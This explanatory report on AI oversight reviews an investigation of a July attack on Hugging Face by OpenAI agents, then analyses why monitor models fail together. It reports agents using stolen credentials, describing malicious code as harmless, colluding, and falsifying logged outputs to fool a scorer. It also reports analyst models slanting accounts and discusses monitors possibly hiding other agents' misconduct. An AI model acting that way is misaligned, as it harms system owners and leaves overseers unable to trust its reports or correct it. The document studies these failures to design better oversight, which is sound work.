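The second reason for caution is that an analyst's account can be slanted. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, so its account was substantially misleading.

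When the investigators had another analyst review the episode, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh. It reasoned that the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. But the message board approval came from other agents, many of which were taking part in the same attack.

Wijk and colleagues did not see either analyst state an outright falsehood, and they have no specific evidence that either played down the deception on purpose. Checking the write-up for false statements might therefore not have exposed the problem. The review didn't correct it either, because the reviewing analyst also tended to take the agents' side.

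In an interview reported in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. This may be because a transcript contains many pages of an agent's own justifications and little from anyone who disagrees.

This slant matters most for the conclusions it would favour. The investigators report that the agents rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. In one possible exception, an agent considered an option that would look "less suspicious". An analyst argued that the surrounding text was about a filter that rejects malicious-looking content, not a person. That may be correct, but a credulous analyst would probably have reached the same conclusion even if it were wrong.

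The finding has some other support. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, and the company's own search for severe deception, still under way, had found nothing notable by then. The investigators also warn that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make the incident look more alarming.

### Could the analyst have lied?

The third reason for caution is that the analysts might have deceived the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the incident, and its copies had cooperated with other agents on activity they knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues write that they "were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected one.

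The analysts had less obvious reason to deceive anyone than the agents in the incident, which were trying to pass a test. But those agents also helped one another when they had nothing to gain, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The investigators worry that reading about this cooperation could have made an analyst more likely to think of colluding with the agents it was studying.

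Greenblatt says the team had no strong reason to believe the analysts would try to sabotage the investigation, but he doubts this will remain true. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) treats the case as an example of a wider problem, where researchers must trust models with extensive responsibilities while some models go badly wrong.

The absence of known lies is weak evidence that the AI analysts were honest, because the investigators could check only a small part of the analysis. It is stronger evidence against clumsy lies about passages the investigators read than against deliberate omissions.

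### Falsified outputs in the transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, an agent had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot.

In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a model to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

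The true number is probably somewhat higher than 96. An earlier search for deception missed this falsification, and a later dedicated search still missed known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More elaborate falsification would be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues think such falsification is unlikely, because they would expect to see cases of intermediate sophistication between crude tests and seamless forgeries, and they found none. Their argument is sensible, but it depends partly on searches by analysts that had missed simpler cases.

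Many agents also tried to edit or delete earlier entries. The investigators found no sign that any succeeded in changing the transcripts OpenAI provided, although they can't rule it out. A tamper-evident log would help detect such edits, but not outputs that were already false when the software recorded them.

Apart from the falsification, most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and lost recent history.

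### Findings with firmer support

Some of the findings are supported by checks that don't depend entirely on an analyst's judgement. On the third visit, the investigators repeated the message tracing with a new random sample of 100 messages. An analyst traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and linked another six to agents in the set, leaving one with no identified author. If those matches are right, agents in the set very probably wrote at least 95% of the messages on the board.

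An analyst also did this work, but its mistakes would be easier to find. Anyone can check a claimed match by opening the transcript at that point and comparing the text. If the analyst misses a match, the transcripts look less complete than they are, which is the safer error. This had happened on the second visit, when the analyst identified which agents wrote three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face and OpenAI's more detailed search identified the writers of six. The tracing doesn't cover messages that the agents exchanged elsewhere, which the investigators believe were a small minority.

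The order of events also has outside support. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the times in between from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the known time. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times were often close together.

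The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. An agent had looked up the time for ten of these, and those times were correct to within seconds. The other ten were estimates, correct to within a few minutes. An estimate could still be hours off where an agent rarely looked up the time.

| Finding | Main support | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The transcripts include nearly all agents active on the board | Random sample of 100 messages, 99 linked to an agent | An analyst did the tracing |
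| Most estimated times are accurate to within minutes | 20 exact times from OpenAI | Larger errors where an agent rarely looked up the time |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified outputs | Search by GPT-5.6 Sol, with cases that people can check | The search missed some cases |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Search by GPT-5.6 Sol | The count depends on the model's classifications |
| 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak wanted information about the scoring or access to it | Analysts' labels | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully |
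| Agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people | Analysts' searches and OpenAI's impressions | The analysts tended to be charitable |
| Almost no agent considered alerting people | Search with ten hits, of which three to six were real | Checking the hits does not reveal missed cases |

The better-supported findings are mostly about how complete the records are and when events happened. Findings about the agents' motives rely much more on the analysts, even though motives matter most for judging how dangerous the agents were. The published quotations show that some agents knew the attack was outside their task and carried on, but we can't tell from them how common this was, because the analysts selected most of the quotations.

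### Colluding models and the lack of time

Critics object that this method would fail completely if the models were working together against people. An analyst protecting other agents could leave out the worst passages, and investigators who read mainly what it selected might never find out, so they would know least about the most dangerous models.

Wijk and colleagues concede that they had no protection against this. They argue that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and that the analysts helped them understand the incident dramatically faster. These are good reasons to have used the analysts, but they do not make the findings more reliable.

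More time would have helped the investigators only to a degree. If a novel's length of text takes ten hours to read, three people would need about eight weeks to read a random 1% of the text, or 13 transcripts of average length. Roughly half of the agents joined the attack, so a sample of that size would be a useful check on what the analysts wrote about common motives. But it would have only a 63% chance of including any of the 96 transcripts with falsified outputs, and the reader would still have to notice the false entry. To find anything rarer, the investigators would have had to rely on an automated search.

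The investigators could reduce the risk of collusion by using analysts from a different developer, although models from different developers may still share some errors. Experiments on the research model behind most of the activity would also have helped, for instance by showing how it behaved under other conditions. The investigators could not run them because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

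Greenblatt expects such investigations to become harder. In this case the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, and they were not much more capable than people in general. Future incidents could involve many more agents, and more of their reasoning might take place inside the model, where it leaves no text to read. He believes such incidents are getting harder to understand faster than better models are improving the help available to investigators. Here the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, and the investigators still came close to missing the falsified records, though one investigation can't establish a trend.

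## Why several models can fail together

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their reading, so any weakness in that model could have affected all of their findings. An obvious remedy is *redundancy*, which in an oversight pipeline means having several models read the same records. Aircraft designers apply the same idea when they install three flight computers instead of one. The argument that redundancy makes a system more reliable has three premises:

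1. Each component is right more often than chance.
2. The components' errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely.
3. The part that combines their results is reliable.

For language models, the assumption of independence is the hardest to defend.

### What independent voters achieve

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a group gains from majority voting if its members err independently. If an odd number *n* of voters are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

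P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly *i* voters are right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose those *i* voters. According to the *Condorcet jury theorem*, if *p* is above one half, P rises toward 1 as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time, and five do so 99.1% of the time. Even if each voter is right only 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

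If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse. A monitor can be accurate overall and still fall below one half on harmful cases. Suppose nine monitors each catch 40% of harmful sessions and almost never raise a false alarm. Each monitor is useful, but a majority vote would catch only about 27% of harmful sessions. Lowering the threshold below five alarms avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

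### A faulty voter

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when every part can fail, including the parts that take a majority vote among the others.

Suppose three components are each wrong with probability η, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong with probability θ = 3η² − 2η³. If the part that counts the votes reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, the final result is wrong with probability

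ε + (1 − 2ε)θ.

If each component is wrong 10% of the time, a vote with a perfect counter cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With a counter that fails 5% of the time, the error rate is 7.5%. With one that fails 10% of the time, it is 12.2%, which is worse than using a single component without a vote. Adding more components can't bring the error rate below the counter's own failure rate.

Von Neumann solved this by duplicating the vote counters too. Each signal runs along many lines, and many counters process it in parallel, so no single failure determines the result. With three-input counters, this can work only if each fails less than one time in six.

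In an oversight pipeline, an ordinary program can count verdicts of "harmful" and "harmless" with almost no risk of error. Summaries are harder to combine, because the language model that merges them may drop a serious event even if every summariser mentioned it.

### Common causes

Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given harmful case is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

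Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as an unusual kind of harm that none of the monitors recognises. This cause affects 2% of harmful cases, and all five monitors miss every one of them. In the other 98%, the monitors err independently, each with a probability *q* that keeps its total miss rate at 10%:

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.082.

The probability that *n* monitors all miss a case is then 0.02 + 0.98qⁿ.

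| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0004% |

With five monitors, the common cause raises the number of harmful cases that all of them miss from one in 100,000 to about 2,000 in 100,000. A second monitor still helps a lot, but monitors beyond the third add almost nothing. Halving the share of misses that have a common cause would reduce joint misses to about 1% of harmful cases, which no number of additional monitors of the same kind could do.

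John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software in an experiment published in 1986. Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases.

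Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. This was far more than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption with high statistical confidence. The programmers had worked separately, but their errors were not independent because some inputs were harder to handle correctly. The result shows that calculations like 0.1⁵ can greatly overstate the benefits of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless.

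### Shared errors in language models

Language models have much more in common than those students did, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same text from the internet. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the models' errors are. They used existing multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm.

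On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

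These percentages matter more for summarisers than for monitors. Two summaries with the same false explanation appear to confirm each other, so an overseer is more likely to believe them. Monitors that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when they are wrong about the same case, so the important number for them is how often that happens.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes both into account. Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement, *c*, with the agreement *e* expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

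κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.44.

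Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained only a little of it.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A judge can favour a related model without recognising it, just by accepting the errors they share.

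### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured in votes how much correlation between models weakens a panel. His panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people.

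If *k* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of *effective votes* is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the whole panel's. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, which gives a panel of nine 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more than about 2.6. The correlation in the example with five monitors is only 0.18, so the assumption that a fifth of misses have a common cause is fairly mild compared with what Kohli found.

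All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An overseer who sees nine matching verdicts will probably feel much surer than this error rate justifies.

Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on similar questions and calculated that together they cast between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

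Part of this correlation may come from the tests rather than the models. Where people disagree about what a sentence implies, the majority opinion may be wrong, and several models may share a reasonable alternative reading. If a benchmark's answer key contains a mistake, all the best models will appear to make the same error, which could also explain some of the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

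Kohli's other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a question, it was worth 2.0. Differences in item difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the shortfall in accuracy. These tests used short questions with fixed answers, though, and correlations might be higher or lower when models search long logs for misconduct.

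### Where the correlation comes from

Models in an oversight pipeline can fail together for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The examples in the table again use the agent that logged in as administrator while speeding up a sales report.

| What the monitors share | How they could all miss the login | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (they are copies of one model) | Every copy accepts the agent's phrase "resolving an access problem" | A different model |
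| Training data | Models from several companies have learned to treat such logins as routine | A method that doesn't use a language model |
| Prompt | The instructions mention deleted files but not unauthorised access | A different question for each monitor |
| Record | Someone has altered line 09:49 | A second source, such as the database's own login list |
| A reason to collude | The monitors notice the login and hide it to protect the agent | Checks by people or unrelated models |

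A second copy of the same model can catch accidental omissions, but it helps much less against a consistent slant. It also does better when it starts afresh. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had a model review its own work for planted errors. A second review in the same session had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a new session. A monitor should therefore not see an earlier monitor's verdict before reaching its own.

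Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to help much. When Kohli changed the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature, his panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Having the judges reason step by step before answering reduced this to 1.94. But all of these prompts asked the same question. Monitors with different tasks, such as one looking for unauthorised access and another looking for misleading statements to users, might make less similar errors.

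Changing the model or prompt cannot correct a false record. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors reading the same misleading source tend to be fooled together, and recommended giving them different sources to check.

Collusion differs from the other causes because the failures are deliberate. In the five-monitor example, colluding monitors could work perfectly on every test and miss only the cases they had a reason to hide. The developers' usual estimates of error rates would not reveal the collusion. The monitors might not need to communicate, since copies of one model could each decide separately to protect the others.

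### Anthropic's case for using Claude to check Claude

Anthropic relies heavily on Claude models to test and monitor other Claude models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an early 2026 version of its internal monitoring, which had the same sequence of monitor, filter and summarisation tool as the later version. The monitor used Opus 4.5 and flagged around 10,000 items a week. The filter and summarisation tool used Sonnet 4.5, so every stage between the log and the researcher who read the results used a Claude model.

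A case reaches the researcher only if each of these stages passes it on, so the stages do not back one another up. Three stages that each lost 10% of harmful cases would together lose 27% if their losses were independent, but only 10% if they all lost the same cases, so correlation can reduce losses here. However, no unrelated model looks for the cases that Claude models tend to miss.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that Claude models collude to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and gives several reasons:

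- Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.
- In a small number of simulated scenarios, a Claude model acting as a monitor had an opportunity to overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself. Anthropic observed nothing concerning.
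- When told that they were grading their own output, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for it, although Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one.
- Opus 4.5, which did much of the grading, had consistently behaved as expected in real use.

The human review is the strongest of these, and Anthropic names it as the main basis for trusting the evaluators. It could reveal both collusion and honest errors that Claude models share, but its ability to do so depends on the number of transcripts read, which Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose the researchers spent 40 hours on the review and took ten minutes per transcript. They would have read 240 transcripts, or 80 random ones if they chose a third at random. If the graders had covered up misbehaviour in 5% of all transcripts, the researchers would have had a 98% chance of reading at least one such case. At 1% the chance falls to 55%, and at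 0.1% to about 8%. The review is therefore good evidence against widespread collusion, but not against collusion limited to a few important cases.

The simulated scenarios are weaker evidence because Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. If Claude models did protect one another, the grader might have done so too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, repeats this part of the defence with Opus 4.6 as the main grader and concedes that the scenarios were "likely not particularly realistic".

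The test for self-preference does not rule out shared errors, because a model that grades its own work impartially can still approve a mistake that it would make itself, as the judges in the study by Goel and colleagues did. The good record of Opus 4.5 has a similar weakness, because Claude models do part of the monitoring that established it. Complaints from users and employees provide some independent evidence, but they are more likely to concern obvious failures than hidden ones.

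Anthropic acknowledges several of these gaps. For example, it did not test its monitors end to end, and researchers read only a handful of transcripts from one of its model-graded tests. Its evidence makes constant collusion among these models unlikely. But the company made its case before the July attack on Hugging Face, in which copies of OpenAI's models helped one another even when they had nothing to gain. The attack involved another company's models in an unusual setting, but it shows that cooperation among copies is a practical concern.

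### Does mixing models help?

Using models from different developers should help against collusion, because a model has less obvious reason to protect a competitor's model than a copy of itself, but it does less against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

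Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of models from different developers on a task closer to log review. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

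This is a worthwhile improvement, but it may not come from mixing models. The pairing of Claude with an outside model did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it has a single author, who could not verify all the records of the Claude reviews. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

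### The cost of weaker monitors

Adding small, cheap models for variety can make majority voting less accurate, even if all errors are independent. Suppose one monitor is right 90% of the time and a company adds two that are each right 70% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker monitors can outvote the strong one.

Correlated errors make it even harder for a panel to beat its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of 15 models on legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) used panels of three small models to judge whether answers were correct. The table compares these panels with Kohli's.

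| Test | Panel size | Majority vote | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other texts | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best of ten panels | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested panels drawn from 30 models. Majority voting beat the strongest member in only 10% of the three-model panels. This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because a company may not know in advance which model is best. When the researchers picked the strongest member using a separate set of questions, as a company would have to, majority voting beat it in 19% of the panels.

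Weaker models are sometimes worth including, though. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 25% to 56% more diverse by the study's measure and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The removed models were among the six most accurate, but they mostly repeated the errors of other strong members, so replacing them improved the panels. Finding such replacements requires test cases with known answers, and a weaker model that makes the same errors as the others does not help. In Song's experiment, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better as a reviewer than Claude reviewing its own work.

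Majority voting also discards many of the correct answers in a varied panel. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but nobody could tell from the votes alone which one. An oversight pipeline may be able to do better, because a monitor that raises an alarm can cite the log lines that caused it, and a person or another model can check them. One correct alarm can then be enough to catch a problem that every other monitor missed. A weak but different monitor is therefore more useful than its accuracy suggests, provided its false alarms don't take up too much of the reviewers' time.

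### Using different methods

Combining language models with other methods may reduce shared causes of failure more than combining models from different companies. A program that searches the raw log for administrator logins will also make mistakes, such as missing a login recorded in an unexpected format, but these are largely unrelated to the mistakes a language model makes.

Such a program doesn't have to be very good to help. In the five-monitor example, about 2% of harmful cases get past all five monitors. Adding five more monitors with the same weakness would leave that figure at about 2%, but adding a simple search that catches half of the missed cases would reduce it to about 1%.

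In one test, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave and then audited it as it would audit a real model before release. Anthropic reports that the audit did not detect the problem, but that its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

A company can check whether its monitors fail for common reasons by giving them all the same seeded faults. If five monitors each miss 10% of 300 seeded faults and their errors are independent, the expected number of faults that all five miss is 0.003, so even one joint miss would be strong evidence against independence. If a fifth of each monitor's misses had a cause shared by all five, the company should expect about six joint misses. People should write at least some of the faults, because a model that writes them may leave out the kinds of harm that both it and the monitors fail to recognise.

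## Rules for combining reports when some are faulty

A company that has several models read the same log needs a rule for combining their reports into one. The rule determines how much damage a faulty report can do, which is easiest to see when the reports are numbers.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose five summarisers count the files that an agent deleted and report 12, 12, 13, 12 and 14. The mean is 12.6, and the median (the middle value when the numbers are in order) is 12. If the last summariser is faulty and reports 5,000 instead of 14, the mean jumps to about 1,010 while the median stays at 12. A single faulty report can move the mean to any value. An attacker would have to control three of the five summarisers to do the same to the median.

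The *breakdown point* of a rule is the largest share of its inputs that can be corrupted without letting an attacker make its output arbitrarily wrong. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. The median has a breakdown point of 40% for five inputs, approaching 50% as the number of inputs grows. A *trimmed mean* drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest values and averages the rest, so it withstands up to *f* corrupted inputs.

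Many monitors give scores on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, which limits how far one faulty monitor can move the mean. With five monitors, the limit is two points, which may still be enough to push a session below the score at which a person would read it.

### When the outlier is right

The median is a good choice when an extreme value is probably a mistake, but in oversight the extreme value may be the only correct one. Suppose seven monitors score a session for risk and give it 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 9, and a person reads any session with a combined score of at least 5. The median is 1, so nobody reads this one. That saves a reviewer some time if the monitor that gave the 9 is faulty. But if that monitor was the only one to detect the administrator login in lines 09:48 and 09:49, the overseer doesn't find out about the login.

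The seven scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can get both right. Taking the highest score would catch the login, but it would also let any faulty monitor send every session to a reviewer.

A company can choose something in between, such as the third-highest score. This is at least 5 exactly when three or more monitors score at least 5. This is a *k-of-n rule*, which raises an alarm when at least *k* of *n* components do. Using the median of seven scores is the same as setting *k* to 4.

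### How many alarms to require

The right *k* depends on how many monitors can raise false alarms and how many can miss harm. Suppose up to *f* of the *n* monitors are faulty and may do anything. The others are honest but make mistakes. At most *a* of these raise a false alarm on any harmless session, and at most *m* miss the harm in any harmful one.

In the worst harmless session, all the faulty monitors raise an alarm together with *a* honest ones. To avoid a false alarm, *k* has to be greater than f + a. In the worst harmful session, the faulty monitors stay silent and *m* honest ones miss the harm, which leaves n − f − m alarms. To catch the harm, *k* can't be greater than that. Both conditions hold only if

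f + a < k ≤ n − f − m.

A whole number fits between these limits only if

n ≥ 2f + a + m + 1.

The faulty monitors count twice because the same monitor can raise a false alarm in one session and stay silent in another.

With seven monitors, two of them faulty, and no false alarms and one miss among the honest monitors, the condition is 2 < k ≤ 4, so the company can set *k* at 3 or 4. Six monitors would also be enough, but only with *k* at 3. The popular two-of-three rule tolerates a faulty monitor only if the other two never make a mistake.

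In practice, the number of honest monitors that make mistakes varies from session to session, so no *k* gives a complete guarantee. The last two columns of the table assume that two of the seven monitors are faulty and always give the most damaging report. They also assume that the five honest monitors each catch 90% of harmful sessions and raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, independently.

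| Rule for seven monitors | Wrong alarms it withstands | Missing alarms it withstands | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one alarm (k = 1) | 0 | 6 | 0.001% | 100% |
| Three alarms (k = 3) | 2 | 4 | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Majority (k = 4) | 3 | 3 | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Unanimity (k = 7) | 6 | 0 | 100% | almost none |

A single faulty monitor can flood the reviewers if any one alarm is enough to flag a session, and it can suppress every alarm if the rule requires unanimity. The choice between the other two rules depends on how much time the reviewers have. Out of a million harmless sessions, requiring three alarms would flag about 49,000 and requiring four would flag about 980. A company that can check the extra 48,000, perhaps with another model, would miss far fewer harmful sessions by requiring only three.

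The "any one alarm" rule can still be right for a component that rarely raises false alarms and that an attacker can't easily influence, such as a short program that searches the log for administrator logins.

The least certain number in the calculation is *f*, because nobody can observe it directly and correlated errors effectively raise it. Seven copies of one model may all be faulty at once, in which case no value of *k* works.

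### Letting a program do the counting

If honest monitors never made mistakes, the formula would require 2f + 1 monitors. Research on Byzantine faults often gives a higher number, 3f + 1, as in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The higher number applies when there is no trusted party to count the votes, as with the generals in Lamport's story. If one of three generals is a traitor, a loyal general who hears two conflicting accounts can't tell which of the others is lying.

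In an oversight pipeline, each monitor can send one verdict to an ordinary program that counts them. A faulty monitor then can't send different verdicts to different recipients, so 2f + 1 monitors are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, even if the faults are malicious. *The Six Sigma Agent* also uses 2f + 1, but for the weaker reason that model errors aren't adversarial.

Leaving the models to agree among themselves works poorly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on any one of their starting numbers, which were whole numbers between 0 and 50. Even without a faulty agent, only 41.6% of the runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, did better than the smaller one, but its success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were.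 When the researchers added malicious agents, they mostly stalled the discussion and rarely got the group to accept a bad value.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, and added a step from classical research on Byzantine faults. Before each round, ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals, as in a trimmed mean. With four malicious agents, the groups reached agreement in 0% to 50% of runs without this filter, depending on the temperature, and in 90% to 100% with it. The filter also worked when it removed more values than necessary. These numbers come from only ten runs per setting. The malicious agents also pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so a subtler attacker might do better.

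This task also had no right answer, so removing an honest agent's value did not make the group's result worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers to compare two ways for agents to decide whose answers to trust. In an earlier method, agents rely on the confidence the others report. In the new one, each agent scores the others' answers itself and discards some of those it rates below its own.

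In one experiment, each group had seven agents, including a malicious one that always claimed to be fully confident. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, relying on stated confidence reduced average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. When the agents did their own scoring, accuracy was 69.5%. An aggregator should therefore not give a summary more weight because it sounds certain. Independent scoring is harder in log review, however, because an agent needs the log to check a summary, whereas it can work out a commonsense question for itself.

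Some systems for coordinating agents rely on a leader, which creates another weak point. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) removes the leader by having some agents write answers in parallel while others independently score them.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical guarantees don't apply to language models, because those guarantees assume deterministic components whose behaviour others can verify, whereas language models are random and opaque. This objection is too strong for a k-of-n rule, which only counts verdicts and allows faulty monitors to behave in any way. The survey's more serious objection is that classical methods assume a fixed number of faulty components, but that number can grow if one compromised model passes malicious instructions to the next.

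### Reports written in prose

Most summaries are text, which has no median because texts can't be ranked from lowest to highest. The usual solution is to have a language model read all the reports and merge them, but nobody can calculate a breakdown point for such a model as they can for a median.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured how much damage one deceptive report can do in a *mixture of agents*, a layered system much like a summarisation pipeline. Three models each respond to a question. Three more read those responses and write improved ones. A final model, the aggregator, merges these into a single answer.

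One test used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The aggregator could not see the passage and relied on the other models' arguments, much as an overseer relies on summaries. In the most severe case, each of the other models saw only part of the passage. With truthful models, the aggregator answered 92.8% correctly, compared with 37.9% when it had no help. When one model in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%.

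The damage was smaller when every model saw the whole passage. One deceptive model reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, and from 98.2% to 71.8% with the much smaller 8B version. But a stronger aggregator is not a reliable defence, because on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended questions, one deceptive model had about the same effect on aggregators of all sizes.

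A deceptive report was also worse than no report. When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive model's contribution, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though the aggregator lost that model's part of the passage. This suggests that a pipeline should discard a summary when there is good reason to distrust it, as long as it flags to the overseer that part of the record is now uncovered.

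The position of the deceptive models mattered too. Three in the first layer reduced the 70B aggregator's accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer reduced it only to 64.2%, because truthful material from the first layer made it harder for them to argue for the wrong answer. When they ignored that material, they did more damage in the second layer.

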